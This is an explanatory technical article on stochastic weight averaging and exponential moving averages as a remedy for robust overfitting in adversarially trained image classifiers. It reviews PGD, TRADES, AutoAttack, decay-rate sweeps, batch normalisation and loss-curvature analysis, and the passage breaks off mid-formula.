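# Stochastic weight averaging as a defence in adversarially trained networks

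## Adversarial training, robust overfitting and the origin of weight averaging

Stochastic weight averaging (SWA) is a technique for training neural networks in which the final network's weights are an average of the weights from the later stages of training. Strictly, SWA counts every saved set of weights equally, but many papers also use the name for an exponential moving average (EMA), in which older weights count for less. Researchers introduced SWA for ordinary image classification in 2018 and applied it two years later to adversarial training, a method that makes classifiers harder to fool with deliberately altered inputs. In adversarially trained networks, resistance to attack on new data tends to peak partway through training and then decline, while performance on the training data keeps improving. Averaging adds almost no computation and often raises accuracy under attack, so it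 has become common in robust training.

### Adversarial examples and the min-max objective

An adversarial example is an input, usually an image, that an attacker has changed slightly so that a network misclassifies it. The altered image typically looks unchanged to a person. The attacker computes the perturbation, most often from the gradient of the network's loss with respect to the pixels.

The threat model is the set of perturbations the attacker can use, and a robustness figure means little without it. The most common threat model in this literature lets each pixel value change by at most 8/255 of its range (an $\ell_\infty$ bound). Another limits the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation (an $\ell_2$ bound), often to 128/255.

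Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put attack and defence into a single formula. Write $f_\theta$ for a network with weights $\theta$, $L$ for the loss, $\mathcal{D}$ for the distribution of images $x$ with labels $y$, and $\mathcal{S}$ for the allowed perturbations. The goal is then

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\right].$$

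The attacker solves the inner maximisation by finding the allowed perturbation that most increases the loss for a given image and weights, and the trainer solves the outer minimisation by finding weights that keep the loss low even under that perturbation. If $\mathcal{S}$ contains only the zero perturbation, the formula reduces to ordinary training.

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so training uses an approximation. The standard one is projected gradient descent (PGD), which starts from a random perturbation inside $\mathcal{S}$ and repeats the update

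$$\delta^{(k+1)} = \Pi_{\mathcal{S}}\Big(\delta^{(k)} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_{\delta} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta^{(k)}),\,y\big)\Big).$$

The sign of the gradient gives, for each pixel, the direction that raises the loss, and the pixel moves in that direction by the step size $\alpha$. The projection $\Pi_{\mathcal{S}}$ then returns the result to the allowed set, which under an $\ell_\infty$ bound means clipping. With a limit of 8/255 and a step size of 2/255, if a step takes a pixel's total change from 7/255 to 9/255, the projection cuts it back to 8/255. Ten steps are common in training, and PGD-20, which uses twenty, is a common test.

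Adversarial training runs this attack on every batch against the current weights, then takes a gradient step on the perturbed images. Single-step versions need much less compute but are prone to catastrophic overfitting, a sudden collapse of robustness to multi-step attacks.

To test whether PGD comes close enough to the true maximum, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that a network robust to PGD would resist any attack that relies on gradients alone. Their best network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, was 46% accurate against the strongest attacks they tried.

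### TRADES

Adversarial training lowers accuracy on unaltered images. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) compared two networks of the same architecture on CIFAR-10. The ordinarily trained network classified 95.29% of clean test images correctly, and the adversarially trained one 85.49%. The researchers also illustrated a more extreme conflict with a toy problem in which points lie on a line and their labels alternate in stripes, each exactly as wide as the maximum distance an attacker can move a point. The classifier that labels every clean point correctly fails on every attacked one, while a classifier that gives the same answer everywhere is wrong on half the points, attacked or not.

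Their analysis splits the error under attack into two parts, the ordinary error and the share of inputs that the network gets right but that sit within the attacker's reach of a decision boundary. The training method they derived from it, TRADES, has one term for each. In the form that later papers use, the objective is

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[L\big(f_\theta(x),y\big) + \beta \max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,f_\theta(x)\big)\right],$$

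where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the prediction on the perturbed image departs from the prediction on the clean one. The weight $\beta$ (Zhang and colleagues write it $1/\lambda$) sets the exchange rate. In their tests on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, a fairly small network, raising it from 0.1 to 5 lifted accuracy under attack from 26.5% to 50.6% and lowered clean accuracy from 91.3% to 81.7%. The usual setting is 6. The second term does not involve the label, so TRADES can also learn from unlabelled images.

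### Measuring robustness

A classifier's clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images it classifies correctly. Its robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a specified attack. Ideally, robust accuracy would count only images that no allowed perturbation could cause the classifier to misclassify. But an attack can miss perturbations that would work, so a poor search can make the measured robust accuracy too high.

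In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) identified two main reasons why PGD can search poorly. The first is its fixed step size, because results depend heavily on the value chosen. The second is the usual cross-entropy loss. Multiplying all of a network's logits (the raw class scores) by a large constant leaves every decision unchanged, but the probability of the favoured class rounds to one and the gradient rounds to zero, so PGD has no direction to follow. In their tests, one CIFAR-10 defence kept 79.67% accuracy against an improved PGD that still used cross-entropy, and 40.22% against their full suite of attacks.

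That suite, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as correctly classified only if all four fail on it. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their step size automatically, one using cross-entropy and the other a loss that is unaffected by rescaling the logits. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted class. The fourth, Square Attack, makes random changes to the image and keeps those that improve the attack, querying the network up to 5,000 times. It uses no gradients, so a defence cannot stop it merely by making the network's gradients uninformative.

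Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic defences. In all but one case it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and in 13 cases the difference exceeded ten percentage points. Adversarially trained networks lost much less accuracy, with the Mądry network falling from 47.04% to 44.04% and TRADES from 56.43% to 53.08%. These drops are still larger than the one or two points that often separate rival training methods, and they vary between methods, so PGD-20 can rank two networks in the wrong order. AutoAttack has since become the common way to measure robustness. The public leaderboard RobustBench had used it to assess more than 120 defence models by the time of *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022).

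### Robust overfitting

In ordinary deep learning, test error usually keeps falling, or at least does not rise, long after the network fits its training set almost perfectly. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* that this does not hold for adversarial training. They repeated the Mądry experiment on CIFAR-10 and tracked robust accuracy on the test set throughout training.

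They trained a Wide ResNet-28-10, a network 28 layers deep and ten times the standard width, for 200 epochs (passes through the training data). They used ten-step PGD with a limit of 8/255 as the attack in both training and testing. The learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, started at 0.1 and fell by a factor of ten at epoch 100 and again at epoch 150. Robust accuracy jumped to 56.8% shortly after the first drop, then declined to an average of 48.6% over the last five epochs. Robust loss on the training data fell throughout. Clean test accuracy rose slightly, from 86.1% to 86.6%, so the decline could not be detected from clean accuracy alone.

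Rice and colleagues called this robust overfitting. It differs from catastrophic overfitting, in which the network adapts to a weak attack and fails against a stronger one even on training images. In robust overfitting, the attack stays the same throughout, but the network stops generalising. They found this on every dataset they tried. The table below gives their error rates as accuracies. The best checkpoint is the set of saved weights with the highest robust accuracy on the test set, and the final figure is the mean over the last five epochs.

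| Dataset | Threat model | Best checkpoint | Final | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% | 6.6 |
| SVHN | $\ell_2$, 128/255 | 74.8% | 73.6% | 1.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% | 8.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | $\ell_2$, 128/255 | 71.6% | 68.9% | 2.7 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% | 6.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | $\ell_2$, 128/255 | 43.2% | 37.5% | 5.7 |
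| ImageNet | $\ell_\infty$, 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% | 22.8 |

The ImageNet row deserves some caution because it comes from further training of a network that another group released, and its final accuracy varied widely from epoch to epoch. TRADES also overfits, and its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 55.0% to 49.4%.

The timing of the decline suggests that the learning rate is involved, but gentler schedules did not help much. They smoothed the curve, but none reached the peak robustness that followed the abrupt drop in learning rate. Wider networks had higher peak robustness but still showed a large gap in robustness between their best and final weights.

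The simplest remedy is early stopping, or keeping the best checkpoint from training. Choosing that checkpoint on the test set, as the table does, gives an unfair advantage, so Rice and colleagues also held out 1,000 training images and used those to choose. With a ResNet-18, the checkpoint chosen this way reached 53.1% robust accuracy on the test set, compared with 53.3% for the best checkpoint.

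Other standard remedies for overfitting did worse when training ran to the end. Penalties on large weights left the ResNet-18 at 47.0% or below. Cutout, which blanks out a patch of each training image, gave 51.2%, and mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels, gave 50.9%. Combining these methods with early stopping improved little on early stopping alone. The one clear exception was adding unlabelled data, with labels assigned by an ordinary classifier. The best checkpoint then reached 59.8%, although accuracy at the end of training fluctuated widely.

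Any later remedy, including weight averaging, therefore has to beat the early-stopped checkpoint to show that it produces a more robust network than was already available. A method can raise the robust accuracy of the final weights by several points, removing most of the overfitting, and still do no better than a checkpoint saved at the right moment. Comparing final weights with and without the method shows only whether it reduces overfitting.

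Rice and colleagues also concluded that, with early stopping, plain PGD training matches TRADES and most of the apparent progress since 2017 disappears. Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) disputed this in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*. They applied early stopping to both methods, used a stronger set of attacks than PGD-20, and measured robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 of 50.80% for plain adversarial training and 51.91% for TRADES. With additional unlabelled images, the figures were 58.41% and 59.45%. The comparison is slightly uneven, because the plain figures are means over ten runs and each TRADES figure comes from the better of two, but the gap of about 1.1 points is well outside the spread of 0.23 to 0.25 points between runs. Without the extra data, training the plain method against perturbations 20% larger than those in the test nearly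 closed the gap, bringing it to 51.81%. Early stopping accounts for much of the improvement that had been attributed to TRADES, though probably not all of it.

### Where weight averaging came from

In 1988 Ruppert proposed averaging the points an optimiser visits, and Polyak and Juditsky developed the idea in 1992. Their work addressed convex problems, where the loss has a single valley. Neural network practitioners sometimes kept an exponential moving average of the weights, but they combined it with a decaying learning rate, and the averaged network usually performed about as well as the unaveraged one.

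Izmailov, Podoprikhin and colleagues (2018), in *Averaging Weights Leads to Wider Optima and Better Generalization*, started from a fully or mostly trained network and continued training with a learning rate that stayed high or cycled between high and low, so that the weights kept moving. They then averaged the weights collected along the way, counting each set equally. They were building on an earlier method that combined the predictions of several networks from one training run, and they wanted a single network that would do nearly as well without having to run them all. Plots of the loss suggested that training circles the edge of a region of good weights and that the average lands nearer the middle, where the loss is flatter. Clean accuracy rose by more than 1.3 points on CIFAR-100, and by 0.8 points for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet after ten epochs of averaging.

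Gains that large are not guaranteed in ordinary training. *When, Where and Why to Average Weights?* (2025) tested a range of tasks and found that adding averaging to a normal learning-rate schedule gave small but consistent improvements, though the advantage shrank towards the end of training. In adversarial training, the unaveraged network deteriorates towards the end, so averaging has more room to help, but the average may also include weights that have already overfitted.

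Three groups, with different aims, introduced weight averaging to adversarial training in September and October 2020, about seven months after Rice and colleagues described robust overfitting.

In *Adversarial Training with Stochastic Weight Average*, first circulated in September 2020, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2021) wanted the benefit of an ensemble, a group of networks whose predictions are combined. Ensembles are a classic way to reduce overfitting, but adversarially training several networks multiplies an already large amount of computation. They also saw a dilemma in how to attack an ensemble during training. Examples that fool one member are not the worst case for the group, while examples that fool the group train each member weakly and make the members more alike. Averaging the weights of a single run avoids most of these problems. After every epoch, they replace the network's weights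 with the average and continue training from there.

Tianlong Chen and colleagues tried to reduce robust overfitting by smoothing the network's outputs and its weights during training. They used weight averaging to smooth the weights.

Gowal and colleagues tested weight averaging as one factor in a broader study. They trained more than 150 robust networks to find out how much robustness adversarial training could achieve with the right combination of loss, network size, activation function and extra data. They cited Izmailov and colleagues for the idea of averaging but implemented it as an exponential moving average, updated at every training step. They knew of no earlier study of how averaging affects robustness, though the paper by Hwang and colleagues had appeared only the month before.

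## How the averaged weights are computed

Weight averaging usually leaves the adversarial training loop unchanged and keeps a second set of weights beside it. The steps are:

1. Train the network adversarially as usual, attacking the current weights on every batch.
2. At a chosen epoch, copy the current weights. This copy is the first value of the average.
3. Keep training, and after every step or every epoch mix the current weights into the average.
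4. At the end, recalculate the batch-normalisation statistics (constants that many networks use to rescale the signals between layers) for the averaged weights.
5. Test the averaged network, computing the attacks against the averaged weights themselves.

In most versions the average has no effect on training, because the attacks and the gradient steps both use the current weights. Hwang and colleagues, however, copy the average back into the network after every epoch.

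### Equal weights, exponential weights and the name SWA

In SWA as Izmailov and colleagues defined it, every set of weights counts equally. Write $\theta$ for the current weights, $\bar\theta$ for the average and $n$ for the number of sets already in it. Each update is then

$$\bar\theta \leftarrow \frac{n\,\bar\theta + \theta}{n+1}.$$

Adding a fifth set of weights to an average of four gives the new set a share of 1/5 and reduces each earlier set's share from 1/4 to 1/5. The result equals the plain mean of all five, but computing it doesn't require storing them separately. With a constant learning rate, Izmailov and colleagues add one set per epoch.

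An EMA uses a fixed mixing proportion instead, and the update usually follows every training step:

$$\bar\theta \leftarrow \tau\,\bar\theta + (1-\tau)\,\theta.$$

The decay rate $\tau$ is the fraction of the old average kept at each update. Weights from $k$ updates ago therefore make up $(1-\tau)\tau^k$ of the average. With $\tau = 0.995$, the newest set makes up 0.5% and the set from 100 updates earlier makes up 0.3%.

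Papers use the name SWA for both equal and exponential averaging of weights, so only the update formula or a stated decay rate shows which one they mean. *Improving Robust Generalization by Direct PAC-Bayesian Bound Minimization* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2022) defines SWA as an exponential running average with a decay rate that is commonly 0.995. It credits SWA to Izmailov and colleagues, who had contrasted their method with exponential averaging.

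Another option is a rolling window, which averages only the most recent sets. *When, Where and Why to Average Weights?* lists one such method, latest weight averaging (LAWA), alongside SWA and EMA. Hwang and colleagues also describe their method as a window, covering the weights after every step of the last four epochs, which on CIFAR-10 makes 4 × 391 = 1,564 sets. An exact window would have to store all 1,564 sets so that it could remove the oldest one at each step. Once four epochs have passed, their printed algorithm instead adds each new set with a weight of 1/1,564 and removes nothing, which is an EMA with a decay rate of about 0.9994.

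The choice of formula may matter little in ordinary training. Morales-Brotons, Vogels and Hendrikx (2024), in *Exponential Moving Average of Weights in Deep Learning*, compared an EMA with equal-weight SWA on standard image classification without attacks. On CIFAR-100, a ResNet-18 had a clean accuracy of 77.63% without averaging, 78.55% with an EMA and 78.69% with equal-weight SWA. For a Wide ResNet-28-10, the figures were 81.07%, 82.72% and 82.71%. The two methods may not match as closely in adversarial training, where the late weights can be much less robust than those from the peak. An equal-weight average counts every set of weights equally, while an EMA gives the peak weights less and less influence as later ones are added.

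### The memory of an exponential moving average

A decay rate such as 0.995 is hard to interpret by itself. A more useful number is the half-life, the number of updates after which the contribution of a given set of weights has halved:

$$h = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln \tau}.$$

For their final models, Gowal and colleagues set $\tau$ to 0.995 per 1,024 training examples. This gives a half-life of about 138 updates, or 141,600 images, which is 2.8 passes through the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. With batches of 512, the average updates twice as often, and they used the square root of 0.995, about 0.9975, which keeps the half-life in images the same.

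This adjustment is easy to miss when copying a decay rate from one paper to another. If a trainer applies a decay rate of 0.995 after every step with batches of 128, the half-life is still 138 updates, but those updates now cover only about a third of a pass through CIFAR-10.

Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness*, averaged over a longer period. They used a decay rate of 0.999 with batches of 512, which gives a half-life of 693 updates, or about 7.1 epochs. They trained for 400 epochs and cut the learning rate by a factor of ten two-thirds of the way through. The remaining 133 epochs amount to almost 19 half-lives, so by the end of training all the weights from before the cut together make up about two millionths of the average. An EMA with this decay rate is therefore still susceptible to robust overfitting, because the average loses robustness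 as the recent weights do. Rebuffi and colleagues did see its robust accuracy decline after the cut.

Immediately after the cut, the average has the opposite problem, because most of it still comes from the earlier phase. Rebuffi and colleagues saw accuracy drop briefly at this point and attributed the drop to averaging very different weights.

The same lag affects the beginning of training if the average starts from the random initial weights. With a decay rate of 0.999 and batches of 512, the initial weights make up 91% of the average after one full pass through CIFAR-10. Morales-Brotons and colleagues avoid this by warming up the decay rate. At update $t$ they use the smaller of $\tau$ and $(t+1)/(t+10)$, which starts at 0.1 and reaches about 0.9 after 90 updates. The single-step method in *Improving Fast Adversarial Training with Prior-Guided Knowledge* (2023) varies the decay rate throughout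 training, based on how robust the current weights are.

### How the decay rate affects robustness

Gowal and colleagues tested nine decay rates with a Wide ResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10, with and without 500,000 additional unlabelled images, against perturbations of up to 8/255. The table gives robust accuracy under their suite of strong attacks, which includes two from AutoAttack. The half-lives follow from the formula above.

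| Decay rate | Half-life (updates) | CIFAR-10 only | With extra data |
|---|---|---|---|
| No averaging | – | 50.80% | 58.41% |
| 0.95 | 14 | 50.46% | 58.12% |
| 0.9625 | 18 | 50.53% | 58.23% |
| 0.975 | 27 | 50.65% | 58.37% |
| 0.9875 | 55 | 51.45% | 58.33% |
| 0.99 | 69 | 51.37% | 58.69% |
| 0.9925 | 92 | 51.44% | 58.74% |
| 0.995 | 138 | 52.10% | 59.14% |
| 0.9975 | 277 | 52.31% | 58.19% |
| 0.999 | 693 | 52.21% | 57.16% |

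Averaging over only the most recent steps gives no benefit. At a decay rate of 0.95, half of the average comes from the last 14 steps, in which the weights barely move, so the averaged network is almost the same as the current one. The three lowest decay rates scored slightly below the unaveraged baseline in both columns, but the differences are small enough to be noise.

On CIFAR-10 alone, longer averaging seems to help. All six decay rates from 0.9875 upwards beat the baseline by at least 0.57 points, more than twice the baseline's spread of 0.23. The best, 0.9975, beats it by 1.51 points. The 1.41-point gain that Gowal and colleagues report in their main text matches the figure for 0.999. But the sweep doesn't show which decay rate is best, because the top three results lie within 0.21 points of one another and each comes from the better of only two runs. Gowal and colleagues chose the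 better run by robust accuracy on 1,024 validation images.

The gain with extra data is less certain. The best result is 0.73 points above a baseline with a spread of 0.25, but it is the highest of nine, so part of the gain is luck. If averaging had no effect and the results varied with a standard deviation of 0.25, the highest of nine would still beat the baseline by almost 0.4 points on average. The smaller gains at 0.99 and 0.9925 make a real effect more plausible, but it could easily be half the size of the gain in the table.

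The drop at the longest memory, a decay rate of 0.999, is larger than that. With extra data, the result was 1.25 points below the network without averaging. The harm a long memory can do by retaining outdated weights does not explain the drop well. The run lasted 19,500 steps, with the last cut in the learning rate three-quarters of the way through, so about seven half-lives remained and weights from before the cut made up less than 1% of the final average. Poor batch-normalisation statistics are another possible cause, but they would probably have lowered clean accuracy too, which at 91.66% was the highest of any setting with extra data. The cause remains unclear, and with only two runs per setting it is hard to know how well the result would repeat.

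It is also unclear what the decay rates in the sweep mean. Gowal and colleagues describe an update after every training step, but specify the decay rate of their final models per 1,024 examples and do not state which convention the sweep follows. With extra data, the batches contained 1,024 images, so the two conventions are equivalent. On CIFAR-10 alone, the batches contained 128 images, so the best decay rate, 0.9975, gives a half-life of 0.7 passes through the data if it applies per step and 5.7 if it applies per 1,024 examples. Anyone reusing the value should try both.

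Since the average does not affect training, one run can supply several EMAs with different decay rates for little extra computation. Morales-Brotons and colleagues keep five in parallel. This gives a cleaner comparison of decay rates than separate runs would, because every EMA averages the same sequence of weights.

### When to start averaging

For an EMA, the starting point hardly matters if training continues for many half-lives afterwards. It matters more for an equally weighted average, because a poor early set of weights counts as much as any other. Izmailov and colleagues start averaging after normal training is complete, or after about 75% of it. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, Hwang and colleagues take an adversarially trained network at epoch 100 and apply their method for another 100 epochs, which keeps the total at the usual 200. On SVHN, they found that overfitting began at very inconsistent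 times, so they averaged from the beginning.

Robust overfitting makes it hard to choose a good starting point for an equal-weight average. In Rice and colleagues' CIFAR-10 run, robust test accuracy peaked shortly after epoch 100 of 200. If averaging started at epoch 100 and ran to the end, half of the averaged weights would come from the last 50 epochs, well past the peak. Starting later would increase that share, and starting earlier would include weights from before the peak. The end of the averaging period therefore matters as much as the start.

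Early stopping on validation data can determine when to end training, and averaging makes the exact timing less important. Without averaging, robust accuracy peaks briefly, and the peak is easy to miss. The averaged network that Gowal and colleagues trained stayed near its highest robust accuracy for about 25 epochs.

### Learning-rate schedules

Averaging can help only if the sets of weights differ. As the learning rate approaches zero, the weights stop moving and their average becomes the same as the current network. This is why Izmailov and colleagues use a high constant rate or a cyclic one. The cyclic rate falls linearly over a set number of steps and then jumps back to its maximum, and they collect the weights at each low point. The constant rate explores a wider region, but the individual networks are worse. The cyclic rate gives each network time to settle before it enters the average.

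Hwang and colleagues found that cyclic learning rates performed worse than a constant one in adversarial training. They still used a higher rate, multiplying the usual learning rate by the number of epochs in the window. With a window of four epochs, their training starts at 0.04 rather than 0.01.

Most of the EMA results in this literature come from the stepped learning-rate schedules already standard for adversarial training. Gowal and colleagues compared schedules without averaging, and steps did clearly better when they trained on CIFAR-10 alone. Cutting the learning rate tenfold at the halfway and three-quarter points gave a robust accuracy of 50.80%, compared with 47.49% for a cosine decline to zero and 47.73% for an exponential decline. With extra data, steps gave 58.41% and the cosine schedule 57.87%. When they combined extra data with averaging and a much larger network, a Wide ResNet-70-16,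 the cosine schedule did 0.24 points better than steps. That margin is about the size of the variation between runs, and even a real difference could not be attributed to averaging, because the network had changed as well.

The evidence on how averaging and the learning rate interact is better for ordinary training. Lowering the rate reduces the random movement that comes from estimating gradients on small batches. Averaging cancels some of the same movement, so *When, Where and Why to Average Weights?* suggests that it may act as a proxy for lowering the rate. Consistent with this, Morales-Brotons and colleagues found that, with a cosine schedule on CIFAR-100, the clean accuracy of their EMA peaked at epoch 150, while the learning rate was still fairly high, and then declined as the rate approached zero. In all their experiments with this schedule, the best stopping point came before three-quarters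 of the planned training.

Adversarial training adds a reason to try stopping early, because robust overfitting becomes severe after the learning rate has fallen. But the results from ordinary training measure only clean accuracy, so they cannot determine when to stop training a robust network.

### Storage and computing time

Keeping the average requires one extra copy of the weights. For a ResNet-50, which has 23.7 million weights, Morales-Brotons and colleagues put the size of this copy at about 90 megabytes. A Wide ResNet-70-16 has 267 million weights, so its copy takes about 1.1 gigabytes at four bytes per weight. Training already needs far more memory for the intermediate outputs of the network's layers, and Izmailov and colleagues estimate that the copy adds on the order of 10% to total memory use. After training, the trainer can delete the unaveraged weights, so the final network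 is no larger or slower than one trained without averaging.

The extra computing time is smaller still. An update is a weighted sum of two sets of weights, and an ordinary gradient step already includes a similar operation. In adversarial training, averaging takes an even smaller share of the total time, because a ten-step attack requires ten gradient computations on every batch before the weights change. Practitioners can also update the average less often. Morales-Brotons and colleagues updated their EMAs every 16 steps and saw no difference from updating at every step. The decay rate must then change to match, with 0.984 every 16 steps corresponding to about 0.999 at every step.

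### Batch normalisation

Batch normalisation complicates averaging because it depends on more than the trained weights. During training, a batch-normalisation layer subtracts the mean of its inputs over the current batch and divides by their standard deviation. At test time it uses a stored mean and standard deviation, which the network normally collects as it trains. The averaged network never processes a batch during training, so it has no stored statistics of its own. Averaging the individual networks' statistics does not give the correct values, because the layers are nonlinear and the signals inside the averaged network are not the average of the signals inside the individual networks.

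Izmailov and colleagues solve this by making one more pass over the training data after training has finished. This pass only measures the mean and standard deviation at each layer, without changing any weights.

With an EMA, people often skip this pass and keep a running average of the batch-normalisation statistics as well. Morales-Brotons and colleagues found that, in ordinary training, this was adequate for short memories but could fail completely for long ones. Recalculating the statistics for the same averaged weights restored the network's full accuracy, so the weights themselves were sound. Recalculation improved clean accuracy at every decay rate they tried, and with it the longest memories tended to do best. They recommend a long memory and a final recalculation when the aim is the best final network. Networks without batch normalisation, such as most transformers, don't have this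 problem.

In adversarial training, the recalculation could use clean images or the perturbed ones the network trained on, and the two may produce different signals. The choice also affects the attacks that Hwang and colleagues train on, because they generate them with the network in test mode. If the statistics were incorrect, those attacks would target a network that behaves differently from the one they intend to train.

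One group of researchers put the averaged weights back into training, so they had to recalculate the batch normalisation statistics after every epoch. Using adversarial examples for this would have meant attacking the entire training set again each time, and with a ten-step attack that would have nearly doubled the computation needed for training. This was a serious concern, so they tried clean images, which need only a single forward pass, and found that the final network performed about as well. The result surprised them, and they called for further study of why it holds. Because their method recalculates the statistics many times during training, the result is weaker evidence for networks where this is done only once, at the end. In that case it is practical to test both options, since one adversarial pass over the training set takes about as much computation as one extra epoch.

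## Why averaging lowers and can flatten the adversarial loss

Averaging can lower the loss by cancelling random error in the weights. It can also flatten the loss by moving the weights to a region where the loss rises more slowly around them. These two effects depend on different conditions and can even work against each other, though people often treat them as one. Examples with a single weight are enough to distinguish them. Adversarial training complicates the analysis because the attack changes whenever the weights do.

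### Noise near a minimum

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates each gradient from a small batch, so it never settles exactly at a minimum. Take a single weight $w$ with loss $\tfrac{1}{2}hw^2$. The minimum is at zero, and the curvature, the rate at which the slope changes, is $h$ everywhere. If the gradient estimate carries independent noise $\xi_t$ with variance $c$, a step with learning rate $\eta$ gives

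$$w_{t+1} = \varphi\, w_t - \eta\,\xi_t, \qquad \varphi = 1-\eta h.$$

Each step shrinks the existing error by the factor $\varphi$ and adds new error with variance $\eta^2 c$. As long as $\eta h$ lies between 0 and 2, the variance $V$ settles where shrinkage and new noise balance. Solving $V = \varphi^2 V + \eta^2 c$ gives

$$V = \frac{\eta c}{h(2-\eta h)}.$$

The expected loss then stays at $hV/2$ above the minimum, however long training continues.

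Now average the weights with an EMA. Weights $k$ steps apart still share some of their noise, and their covariance is $\varphi^k V$. Adding up the contributions of all pairs of weights in the average gives

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar w) = V\cdot\frac{(1-\tau)(1+\tau\varphi)}{(1+\tau)(1-\tau\varphi)}.$$

In *Which Algorithmic Choices Matter at Which Batch Sizes?*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2019) derived this factor for a model with many weights. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026) derived it again for a single weight in *Large Diffusion Models Need More Than EMA*, a study of image generators.

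The factor depends on two timescales. An EMA with a decay rate of 0.995 covers roughly $1/(1-\tau) = 200$ steps, while the effect of old noise on the SGD weights takes roughly $1/(\eta h)$ steps to fade. If it fades quickly, the average contains many nearly independent errors, which cancel, but if it fades slowly, all the weights in the average share much the same error. For small $\eta h$ the factor is close to $(1-\tau)/(1-\tau+\eta h)$. The table gives exact values for a learning rate of 0.1.

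| Curvature $h$ | Steps to forget noise | Variance left, $\tau = 0.995$ | Variance left, $\tau = 0.999$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 4.5% | 0.9% |
| 0.1 | 100 | 33% | 9.1% |
| 0.01 | 1,000 | 83% | 50% |
| 0.001 | 10,000 | 98% | 91% |

Averaging therefore mostly removes error along sharp (high-curvature) directions. A learning rate of 0.1 is a reasonable choice here, even though stepped schedules have usually reached 0.01 by the time averaging matters. Most training adds momentum, which carries part of each step into the next. Zhang and colleagues show that, at small learning rates, a momentum of 0.9 has much the same effect as multiplying the learning rate by ten.

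How much averaging lowers the total loss depends on how curvature and noise are spread over the directions. The noisy quadratic model of Zhang and colleagues has 10,000 directions with curvatures 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and the noise variance in each direction equals the curvature. They found that this relation held closely in a convolutional network and moderately well in a transformer. With these values and a learning rate of 0.1, the formulas above imply that averaging removes 37% of the loss due to noise at a decay rate of 0.995, and 53% at 0.999. Most of the remaining loss is in the many flat directions.

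Along those flat directions, the weight may also still be moving towards the minimum when training ends, and averaging makes this worse because the average trails behind the current weight. With $h = 0.01$ and no noise, an EMA with a decay rate of 0.995 is 25% further from the minimum than the current weight, so its loss along that direction is 56% higher. *Understanding SGD with Exponential Moving Average* (2025) likewise separates the error in linear regression into one part from the starting point and another from noise. A longer memory reduces the noise but increases the lag.

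Lowering the learning rate reduces the same noise, but it also slows progress along the flat directions, whereas averaging lets the underlying weights keep taking large steps. The two methods can also be combined. Hu and colleagues trained an image generator with 675 million weights and began decaying the learning rate at five different points late in training. Adding an EMA improved image quality in all five cases, so some noise remained for it to remove even after the learning rate had fallen a hundredfold.

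In ordinary training, small networks behave much as the quadratic model predicts. Zhang and colleagues trained a small ResNet on CIFAR-10 and a simpler network on handwritten digits. At small batch sizes, SGD with an EMA reached a target training accuracy in fewer steps than SGD alone. The advantage shrank as the batches grew, because a large batch already gives a fairly precise estimate of the gradient.

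The model assumes fresh data at every step, so it leaves out overfitting, which is important in adversarial training. It can explain why an averaged network has a lower loss than the noisy weights around it, but not why the robust accuracy of those weights declines late in training, or whether averaging slows that decline.

### Flatness and asymmetric valleys

A quadratic loss has the same curvature everywhere, so averaging weights lowers the loss but cannot reach a flatter region. Averaging can do that only when the curvature varies across weight space.

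A simple example is $L(w) = e^w - w - 1$, which has its minimum at zero and rises steeply to the right and gently to the left. Its curvature at $w$ is $e^w$. Suppose that SGD visits $w = 1$ and $w = -1$:

| | $w = 1$ | $w = -1$ | Mean of the two | Midpoint, $w = 0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.72 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0 |
| Curvature | 2.72 | 0.37 | 1.54 | 1 |

The midpoint has less curvature than the two points have on average, but more than the point at $-1$. Averaging has therefore improved on the typical iterate (a set of weights visited in training) but not on the flattest one.

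This distinction matters less with many weights. Suppose there are 100 independent directions, each with this loss, and an iterate sits at $+1$ or $-1$ at random in each. It is on the steep side in about half the directions, so its mean curvature is close to 1.54, with a standard deviation of about 0.12. An iterate could be on the gentle side in every direction, but training would practically never produce one. The average has curvature 1 in every direction, so it is flatter than almost any iterate that SGD would reach.

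This result depends on the shape of $e^w$. The curvature at the midpoint is below the mean curvature only when the curvature, plotted against $w$, bends upwards. For the loss $1 - \cos w$, the curvature bends downwards between $w = -1$ and $w = 1$. At both of those points the loss is 0.46 and the curvature is 0.54. Averaging them gives $w = 0$, where the loss is zero but the curvature is 1, the highest in the valley.

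Noise has a further effect on a lopsided loss, because it shifts the centre of the weights that SGD visits. Hu and colleagues prove this for

$$f(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}w^2 + a(\sin w - w), \qquad 0 < a < 1,$$

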